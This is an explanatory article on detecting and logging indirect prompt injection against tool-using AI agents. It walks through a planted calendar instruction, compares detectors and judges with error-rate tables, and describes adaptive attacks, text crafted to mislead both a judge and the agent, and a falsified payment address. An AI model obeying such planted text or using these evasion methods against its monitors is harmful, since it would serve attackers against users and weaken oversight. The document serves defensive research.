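# Detection and audit logging as defences against prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

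## How malicious text reaches an agent through its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's task by calling tools, which are functions that search an inbox, open a web page, read a file or make a payment. A tool output is what a tool returns to the agent. Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text the model will process, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in content that the agent reads while working on an ordinary task, and the user may not notice.

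The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when discussion centred on people who typed hostile prompts themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that fetching documents for a model blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker can therefore target a system without having access to it, by planting text in something it will later fetch. The channels they listed include public web pages, social media posts, code repositories, emails and images, and they demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion tools. The outcomes ranged from stolen data to falsified summaries. Agents have since increased the potential harm, because planted text can lead a model with the necessary tools to send mail or move money.

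### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern.

1. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt. It holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments.
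3. If the model has requested a call, the harness runs it and appends the tool output to the prompt.
4. The harness submits the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer.

The model itself never touches the inbox or the bank account. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) expresses an agent's tool-calling loop in notation. Let T be the user's task, M the model, C₁ the first tool call and O₁ its output. The second call is then C₂ = M(T, C₁, O₁), the third is C₃ = M(T, C₁, O₁, C₂, O₂), and so on. An attacker who can write part of O₁ therefore controls part of the input from which the model computes C₂ and every later call, without changing the task or the model.

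Malicious text can keep influencing an agent after the tool call that introduced it. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the history carries over into the user's later requests. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so text that enters at the third call may still be in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has summarized the history. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief of June 2026, warns that planted instructions can remain in that memory and resurface long after the original source is gone.

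### One calendar entry, followed through the loop

Yu and colleagues reproduce the messages of one test task in full. The user, a fictional employee named Emma Johnson, asks for the number of appointments she has on 15 May 2024 and a summary of their descriptions. The model calls a calendar function with the date as the only argument. The function returns three entries: a team meeting at ten, a lunch, and an introductory meeting with clients at three. Each entry has a title, description, location, times and list of participants. Two participants in the client meeting have addresses outside Emma's company.

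Suppose that one of those outsiders created the entry and added to its description an instruction to send an email to a certain address. The call was still legitimate, and the function correctly returned what the calendar contains. The harness appends the three entries to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model treats the added instruction as part of its task, its next output is a call to the email function, and a harness without further checks will run it. The model may then correctly tell Emma that she has three appointments.

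In the test, the email is a harmless greeting. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, analyse the more serious case, in which the unwanted call sends the attacker private information from the prompt. Their attacker cannot alter the user's request and does not know the private information beforehand. The attacker only needs to control some data that the agent is likely to retrieve.

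Emma asked for the descriptions, so ignoring the description field would not solve her problem. Yu and colleagues observe that tools often return more fields than a task requires, and that an agent can discard the extra fields or require a fixed format such as a date. Free text that the user wants summarised has no such format.

### Why position in the prompt does not settle the matter

Emma could tell her own question from a stranger's calendar entry, but the model receives both as part of one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters data into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised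 queries, which pass commands and data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Tool outputs arrive later as items of their own type. These labels help only if training has taught the model to give them the right weight, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found reason to doubt that it does. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to treat system text as instructions and user text as data, using only harmless examples.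 The model then resisted many of the attacks they tested. But when they placed a few general sentences before the main system instruction, its success rate on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The model had learned to follow whatever was nearest the beginning of the prompt, where the system instruction had always been during training.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave a GPT-3.5 model with security training a rule for refusing certain requests, along with an instruction to disregard the rule. The model refused 99.8% of the time when that instruction came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system role, which had the authority to lift the rule. Without the security training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training had taught the model to recognise a suspicious phrase and had made it less sensitive to which role the phrase came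 from. These models are older and smaller than those in use now, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that newer ones also identify the speaker by how the text sounds, whatever its label.

Making a model more capable does not by itself remove this weakness. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because the attack also relies on the model following instructions.

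A different architecture might narrow the gap. An ordinary model converts a word into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a modification that rotates the embeddings of data, so that they differ from those of instructions before the model processes them. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. However, the models still learn this behaviour, so the change does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does. It also depends on the surrounding software marking the right text as data.

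### Where a defence can act

Emma's calendar request passes four points at which a defence could have prevented the email.

Developers can train the model to read the planted sentence as calendar content on its second pass and carry on. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini, Google's model, on examples of attacks, which made it harder to mislead without noticeably weakening its other abilities, though they consider such training insufficient alone. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse.

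Screening happens earlier, between the calendar function and the prompt. A detector is a program or model that scores each tool output for planted instructions, and the harness withholds any output that scores too high. A task-aware judge is a general language model that receives both the user's request and the tool output, and is asked whether the output tries to redirect the agent. Detectors are easy to adopt because they require no change to the agent or its model. OpenAI argues against relying on them, saying that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering. An email that presents an improper data transfer as routine office business contains no telltale phrase. Recognising it is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the detector often lacks the context that would expose it.

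An action check compares a tool call with the user's request after the model proposes the call and before the harness runs it. Emma asked for a count and a summary, neither of which involves sending mail, so the check can stop the email without examining the calendar entry. The comparison is harder when the request is open-ended, such as a request to deal with everything in the inbox.

Design-time prevention means building the agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger certain actions, even if no one detects the attack. An agent that answers questions about appointments can do without an email function, and without one, no calendar entry can make it send an email. David C favours such safeguards, which do not depend on a model's judgement, and recommends giving a model no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, track where each piece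 of data came from. However, restrictions make an agent less useful, and restrictions on actions give little protection when the attacker wants a false answer. For example, a calendar entry could make the agent misreport Emma's afternoon without using a forbidden tool.

The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone. It suggests combining fixed limits with classifiers, which make attacks less likely to succeed but can't stop them all.

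An audit log supplements these defences with a preserved, time-ordered record of what an agent received, did and was allowed to do. The log cannot stop an attack by itself, but it can record what the model produced, how the detector scored each output, what the action check decided and which permissions were in force. The Forum regards the harness as a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed calls can give early warning. In Emma's case, the mailbox alone would show a message sent from her own account. To connect that message with the client meeting, an investigator needs provenance, a record of where the data came from and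 how it reached the action.

### How researchers count errors

Comparing these defences requires several measures. Liu assembled a test set of 585 harmless and 432 injected tool outputs for *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). The first two rows of the table show the results for a hypothetical detector that flags 6 of the harmless outputs and 324 of the injected ones. The third row is a real result from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no added defence.

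| Measure | What it counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Harmless items that the detector or check flags | 6 of 585 | 1.0% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Malicious items that the detector or check flags | 324 of 432 | 75.0% |
| Attack success rate | Attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal | about 300 of 629 | 47.7% |

A detector usually produces a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an output counts as malicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Liu focuses on the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones in real use. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool outputs, of which 100 carry an injection. At the rates in the table, the detector would flag 75 injected outputs and about 1,025 harmless ones, so 93% of its alarms would be false. False alarms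 can also interrupt harmless tasks. If one false alarm halts a task, a detector with an FPR of 10% would halt about a third of harmless tasks that involve four tool outputs, assuming its errors are independent.

The attack success rate depends on the whole agent, because an injection that gets past the detector does no harm if the model disregards it or an action check stops the resulting call. Debenedetti and colleagues also noted that weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had misled them, which lowers the rate. An agent that refused every request would score zero, so researchers also report utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes.

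All these figures depend on which attacks were used in testing. Many evaluations use a fixed set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority. Liu therefore treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds.

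### AgentDojo as a test environment

Emma's calendar comes from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built to test agents that use tools on untrusted data. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version contained 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 security cases. For each case, the software plants the attacker's text where a third party could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and then runs the agent. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The designers avoided using a language model for this check because an injection might mislead that model too.

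AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs of user task and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version, contributed corrections and new attacker goals involving large-scale data theft. Results from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks. Some of AgentDyn's tool outputs contain third-party instructions that help with the user's task, so a defence that blocks every instruction in a tool output would fail those tasks.

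## Screening tool outputs before the agent reads them

Published methods of screening tool outputs differ mainly in what they use besides the text. Small classifiers use only the text. Task-aware judges also use the user's request, and AlignSentinel uses measurements from inside a model as it processes the request and the text. DataSentinel tests how a second model responds to the text, and tool-result parsing passes on only the data that the task needs.

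### Small text classifiers

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source set of safeguards for agents that Meta also uses in production. Its screening layer is Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier. Developers assign one or more scanners to each kind of message, so Prompt Guard 2 reads tool outputs only if the developer has assigned it to them. Each scan returns a score, a reason and a decision to allow or block the message. In an example on the software's package page (Meta, *LlamaFirewall*), a question about the weather scores 0.0 and is allowed, while an attempt to override the system's instructions scores 0.95 and is blocked.

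Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes the larger model, which has a multilingual core of 86 million parameters. The smaller has 22 million and works best in English. Both score how strongly a string fits each of two labels, benign and malicious, and neither can write text or call a tool.

The classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. For longer text, Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends scanning several segments in parallel. Liu, who compared fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs, gave each output the score of its highest-scoring segment. Taking the maximum makes sense because one planted sentence can be enough to mislead an agent, and an average would dilute that segment's score with those of the harmless text around it. The harness then compares the output's score with the threshold, which was 0.5 by default in Liu's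 tests.

Emma's three calendar entries would probably fit into one segment, but a web page of 5,000 tokens needs ten, and each could trigger a false alarm. If every harmless segment had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the errors were independent, the harness would flag almost 10% of harmless pages of that length.

Splitting can also cut a planted instruction in two, so that neither segment contains enough of it to score highly. Sheltron, another classifier in Liu's comparison, uses overlapping windows, which reduces this risk. For most of the other detectors, Liu followed their documentation and truncated long inputs at the limit. An instruction near the end of a long page would never reach these classifiers.

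Prompt Guard 2 also has a narrow target. Meta trained it to label text as malicious if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found that category too broad to be useful and dropped it. The classifier may therefore miss an attack that reads like ordinary office correspondence.

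The training data combined public datasets, synthetic injections and attacks that Meta's testers had used against earlier versions. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong label, Meta added a penalty based on "energy", a number computed from the classifier's raw scores. A strongly negative energy means the classifier treats a text as familiar. Penalising such values on harmless examples keeps the classifier from fitting them too closely, which, according to Meta, reduces false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of text. Meta also changed how the classifier breaks text into tokens, so that extra spaces or fragmented words are less likely to hide an attack. Meta warns that attackers may still find ways around the classifier, and recommends training it further on the application's own data.

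### Task-aware judges

A text classifier doesn't know what Emma asked for. A task-aware judge does, and it needs no special training. Liu asked a general language model for a plain yes or no on whether a tool output tried to redirect the assistant, with no explanation. Liu took the probabilities that the model's first word would be "Yes" or "No" and computed

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The harness can compare this score with a threshold, as it does with a classifier's score. Liu used the models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for this.

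An operator can change what a judge looks for by rewriting its question, but the verdict depends on the wording. Liu asked the judge about actions and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. That exception is sensible for an inbox, where colleagues constantly ask each other for things, but it may also have led the judge to miss other attacks. On a separate benchmark, the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so it is unknown how much the wording contributed.

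*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler judge, the model Mistral-7B, which did not receive the user's task. When asked whether a text contained injected instructions, it flagged 89% to 100% of the harmless samples, depending on the type of task. The two experiments used different models and data, so they do not isolate the value of knowing the task, but they show that a judge can be almost useless with a poorly chosen question or model.

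### A detector trained against an attacker

Liu and colleagues' DataSentinel builds on an older technique called known-answer detection, which gives a model a simple task and checks whether the tool output distracts it, rather than asking the model for its opinion of the output.

To screen a tool output, the harness generates a random secret key that an attacker cannot know, even one who knows how the test works. It then prompts a separate detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the tool output. The output passes if the model's answer contains the key. Otherwise the harness raises a flag, because the model has probably followed an instruction in the output instead.

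An ordinary language model performs this test unreliably. Liu and colleagues found that it failed to repeat the key for up to 10% of harmless texts, depending on the task. It also missed up to 21% of attacks from an automated optimisation method. They trained the detection model to be more vulnerable to planted instructions, because a model that is easier to distract gives a clearer signal.

The training simulates a contest. Let K(x) be the detection model's loss on repeating the key after reading text x, which is low when the model is likely to repeat it. Let G(x) be the loss of the agent's own model on producing the output the attacker wants, which is low when the attack works. The simulated attacker looks for malicious text that minimises

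K(x_malicious) + α · G(x_malicious),

because it wants to pass the test and still mislead the agent. The defender adjusts the detection model to minimise

−K(x_malicious) + β · K(x_harmless),

averaged over many examples, so that the model loses the key when it reads malicious text and repeats it otherwise. The weights α and β set the balance between the two aims on each side, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1. Each round of training has three steps:

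1. The program takes one of 500 summarisation tasks as the attacker's goal and treats the others as users' tasks.
2. It keeps the detection model fixed and searches for malicious text that best serves the attacker.
3. It keeps that text fixed and adjusts the detection model.

Three rounds were enough. The training took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a rental cost of about $0.90.

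The resulting detector raised almost no false alarms on the seven language tasks in the evaluation, and it missed at most 7% of attacks of nine existing kinds. Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, including one that optimised the entire text with full access to the detection model but not to the key. The detector missed no more than 6% of these for six of the seven user tasks. The exception was sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87% when the attacker's goal was also sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker can mislead the model with deceptive content instead of an instruction, so nothing distracts the detection model from its key.

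The test also leaves out the user's request, so it cannot distinguish a hostile instruction from a helpful one. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DataSentinel on harmless tool outputs, about half of which contained legitimate instructions. It flagged 46% and 48% of the outputs in two of the eight application areas, but no more than 6% in each of the other six.

### Attention as a signal

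Tool outputs can contain instructions that help with the user's task, such as a grammar checker's advice to a writing assistant to shorten its sentences. Jia and colleagues therefore sort tool outputs by whether they contain an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. The AlignSentinel classifier uses a model's attention weights to distinguish these three categories.

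When a language model processes a token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each of the other tokens available to it. Every layer has many "heads", and each head computes its own set of weights. AlignSentinel takes the weights that connect the tool output to the user's request. In a model with L layers and H heads per layer, each pair of one output token and one request token yields L × H numbers, or 1,024 for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. A calendar result of 200 tokens and a request of 30 tokens form 6,000 pairs.

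The simpler variant averages those 6,000 lists into one and passes the result to a small neural network, which returns a probability for each category. The other variant transforms each list with part of the network before averaging. This takes more computation, but it preserves local irregularities that early averaging would blur, and it generally made fewer errors. Jia and colleagues observed that attention from tool outputs to the user's request is weaker when the outputs contain conflicting instructions, a difference the classifier can learn from.

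The training and test data were synthetic examples that GPT-4o wrote for 80 fictional agents, with no agent appearing in both sets. Across three open models and both variants, the average false-positive rate on tool outputs was 1–3%, and the classifier missed 2–5% of the injected ones. Most of the remaining errors were harmless confusions between helpful instructions and plain information. Sorting into three categories worked better than splitting outputs into malicious and harmless, because helpful and hostile instructions can use similar words.

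AlignSentinel needs access to a model's attention weights, which a company running an open model has but a customer using a closed model over the internet usually does not. Jia and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which slightly increased the share of missed injections but became much less effective at misleading the model. That result is encouraging, though the attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps, and evading the detector carried a tenth of the weight of its other goal.

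### Passing on only the data the task needs

Tool-result parsing extracts the data the agent needs from a tool's output instead of judging the output as a whole. When the agent proposes a tool call, ParseData, the first module that Yu and colleagues designed, prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format and its logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only the data that meets this description, and the agent never receives the rest. If the agent needs an email address from a contact record, it gets the address without the free-text comments stored beside it.

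Emma's request for a summary of her appointments requires the free text, so extraction alone may preserve a planted instruction. A second module, CheckTool, handles this case by giving the text to a language model and checking whether the model responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent. Otherwise, CheckTool either rejects the text and returns an error or asks the model to remove the passage that triggered the call. A harmless email that asks for a meeting could also trigger a tool call.

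Yu and colleagues tested the modules on AgentDojo with three fixed attacks. The table shows results for the most effective one, with and without ParseData followed by CheckTool. The last two columns show how many user tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
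| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The modules stopped nearly all of these attacks but severely reduced task completion. With qwen3-32b, CheckTool alone reduced it to 42%, compared with 64% for ParseData, because the model mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. Giving ParseData the full conversation raised completion to 72% with qwen3-32b but lowered it from 38% to 26% with llama-3.1-70b, so the added context helps only if the model can use it.

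Parsing also fails when the attacker supplies a false value instead of an instruction. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a doctor whose address the attacker has changed in the contact record. The false address has the right format, and the agent sends the requested payment to the wrong person. The agent makes no unexpected tool call, so neither module reacts.

### When the detector is itself a language model

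A judge reads its question, the user's request and the tool output as one sequence of tokens, just as the agent reads its own input. Only training helps it assess the tool output rather than obey it. An attacker who expects a judge can therefore write text for both the judge and the agent, and Yu and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason not to rely on detection prompts. A judge that only answers yes or no can do limited damage, because it cannot take actions such as sending an email. At worst, it fails to flag a malicious output, and the agent reads that output without protection. Small classifiers do not follow instructions, but an attacker can still search for wording that lowers their scores.

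DataSentinel and CheckTool raise an alarm when their detecting model obeys planted text. An attacker must then find text that misleads the agent but not the detecting model. This is harder, but it may be possible because the two models receive different prompts and may have been trained differently. ParseData is more exposed in one respect, because its language model writes the text that the agent will read. If planted instructions mislead that model, it could pass them on. Its format rules can't reliably prevent this, because the same model applies them.

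Another way to protect a model from hostile text is to withhold the text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which classifiers approve actions in place of the user. The classifier that checks actions never receives tool outputs. A screening model cannot be protected this way because it has to read the text it screens.

### Delay and computation

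In Meta's tests on an A100 graphics processor, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model took 92.4 milliseconds to process a 512-token segment, and the smaller model took 19.3 milliseconds. The larger model would take almost a second to process ten segments in sequence, and less in parallel.

Liu and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds per DataSentinel check with a 7-billion-parameter detection model, on a different processor. A 1-billion-parameter version took 0.7 seconds and was nearly as accurate. They consider the delay minor because the main model took 15.3 seconds to process a task in their experiments. But an agent repeats the check for every tool output, so a hundred outputs would add more than two and a half minutes with the larger detection model.

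A task-aware judge like those Liu tested requires one pass per output through a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least 25 times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, even counting the latter's vocabulary tables. Parsing requires more queries, because ParseData queries a language model before and after the tool call, CheckTool adds a third query, and cleaning the text adds a fourth. AlignSentinel can reuse attention weights if the agent's own model already computes them, but the number of token pairs grows with the product of the output and request lengths.

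### What happens after a flag

A detector's score does not determine what the harness should do with a suspicious output. The main options affect the agent and the user differently.

| Response | What the agent receives | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the output | Nothing, or an error message | The agent lacks data it may need |
| Clean the output | The text without the suspicious passage | The agent may lose a harmless passage |
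| Stop the task | Nothing further | The user loses the task |
| Ask a person | The output, if the person approves it | The user has to interrupt other work |
| Add a warning | The full output and the warning | The agent may distrust sound data |

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* illustrates dropping a flagged tool output with the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review site where an attacker has hidden instructions. If the Prompt Guard 2 scan detects them, LlamaFirewall drops the page, so the instructions never enter the prompt. If the scan misses them, the agent may adopt the attacker's goal, and a separate check of the agent's behaviour has to stop it before it sends the user's data to the attacker.

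Dropping flagged outputs gives strong protection against the attacks the detector catches, but a detector that flags too many harmless outputs makes the agent much less useful. Yu and colleagues tested an older classifier that rejected suspicious outputs. With no attack present, it cut task completion from 62% to 39% with gpt-oss-120b and from 84% to 37% with qwen3-32b.

The timing of a false alarm matters too. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation, which the detector PIGuard flags with the maximum score of 1.00. The password has already been changed, but if the confirmation is dropped, the agent has no evidence of this and might try again or give up before paying the bill.

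Cleaning the output would let Emma receive her three appointments without the planted sentence. This works only if the cleaner removes the whole instruction and nothing else, and the CheckTool results show how often a model can remove something important. A warning or a rejection avoids that error because neither changes the data.

Asking a person lets someone who knows the task's purpose decide, but people tire of repeated questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Those prompts concern actions rather than suspicious text, but frequent false alarms from a detector could easily produce the same habit. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the cautious alternative is to stop.

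In Claude Code's auto mode, a program on Anthropic's servers called the prompt-injection probe scans the results of file reads, web requests, shell commands and external tools before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe passes it on with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. For example, if the agent opens a web page that contains both documentation it needs and a planted command, it can still use the documentation, and the warning gives it a reason to disregard the command.

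A false alarm does little harm under this arrangement, because the agent still has all the data. But a correct alarm does not keep the attacker's text out of the prompt, so an attack could succeed without evading the probe if the agent followed the planted text despite the warning. The probe's protection therefore depends on how reliably the model heeds warnings. Anthropic leaves out this possibility when it argues that an attack must evade the probe and also produce an action that the separate action check accepts. Anthropic gives error rates for the action check but none for the probe, so the post does not show how much the warning contributes.

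Auto mode handles subagents, which carry out parts of a task for the main agent, in a similar way. If a review of a subagent's actions raises suspicion, the system adds a security warning to the subagent's results instead of discarding them.

How the system responds to a flag also affects where an operator can sensibly set the detector's threshold. If every flag stops the task, the threshold has to be high enough to keep false alarms rare, which lets more attacks through. If a flag only adds a warning, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks, but a warning gives weaker protection than stopping the task.

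## How accurate screening is on the outputs agents see

A detector's scores on ordinary tool outputs limit how low an operator can set its threshold. Public benchmarks rarely measure this because they mostly contain prompts, emails and documents, whereas a detector inside an agent reads database records, lists and short confirmations. Liu tested fifteen detectors, including both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and the Qwen and Llama judges, to see whether benchmark scores predict how detectors behave on such outputs.

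### Building test sets with known answers

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a sequence of tool calls that solves each user task. Liu ran these calls in an environment without planted text and recorded each output exactly as an agent would receive it. The 97 tasks yielded 339 harmless outputs. Liu used no language model in this process, so a model's mistakes could not affect the data.

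Liu put one of AgentDojo's standard attacks into every place where a third party could have written text, then ran the same calls again to obtain malicious outputs. An output counted as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run. Liu first searched each output for the attacker's text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

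Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. The benchmark provided 1,533 harmless outputs in a different data format. Because τ-bench contains no attacks, Liu took 62 from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated tool responses. Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write, and this produced 584 injected outputs.

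BIPIA, the remaining test set, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with and without planted instructions. These are documents rather than tool outputs, but people often use BIPIA scores to choose detectors. In 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

### Rankings change between test sets

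The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the TPR columns, Liu set a separate threshold on each test set so that 1% of its harmless items were flagged.

| Detector or judge | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | TPR on AgentDojo | TPR on τ-bench | TPR on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
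| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
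| Llama judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some of these, such as the password confirmation, scored as high as any attack. Limiting false alarms to 1% therefore requires a threshold above the scores of nearly all the harmless outputs, and only 2.1% of the injections score high enough to be caught.

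The fifteen detectors' ranking on BIPIA did not predict their ranking on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, neither figure differs significantly from zero, though a moderate relationship between AgentDojo and τ-bench remains possible.

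False alarms were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 between detectors' false-positive rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench. But results on ordinary prose were a poor guide to false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. Liu therefore recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, which requires no attacks.

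The judges came closer to the best detectors than most small classifiers did, but their results are less precise than they look in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the Llama judge on AgentDojo runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. At an FPR of 1%, only about six of the 585 harmless outputs may exceed the threshold, so a few high scores can shift it considerably. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, which favours every detector, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the agent's traffic.

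### Familiar inputs and familiar attacks

Liu examined the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. Liu tested only attacks from the other half. None of these appeared in PIGuard's training data, but they came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables. The score of 95.1% therefore measures performance on material similar to PIGuard's training data.

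PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts outside any tool output. This let Liu separate the effect of familiar attack text from that of familiar surrounding input. Familiar attack text gave PIGuard no advantage inside τ-bench outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the injections that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not.

By contrast, Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found no AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA attacks in the agent-related parts of its training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu concludes that training on inputs of this form matters more than training on the attacks themselves.

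The comparison within PIGuard includes only nine unseen attacks, but it supports that conclusion well because the detector stays the same. The comparison between detectors is weaker evidence. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet the larger model caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Evidently, training on agent inputs helps but is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Liu's search also found only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrased attacks.

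Formatting alone can change a detector's false alarm rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about three quarters of the injections. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These adjustments take almost no effort, but they did not make a poorly matched detector accurate. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections.

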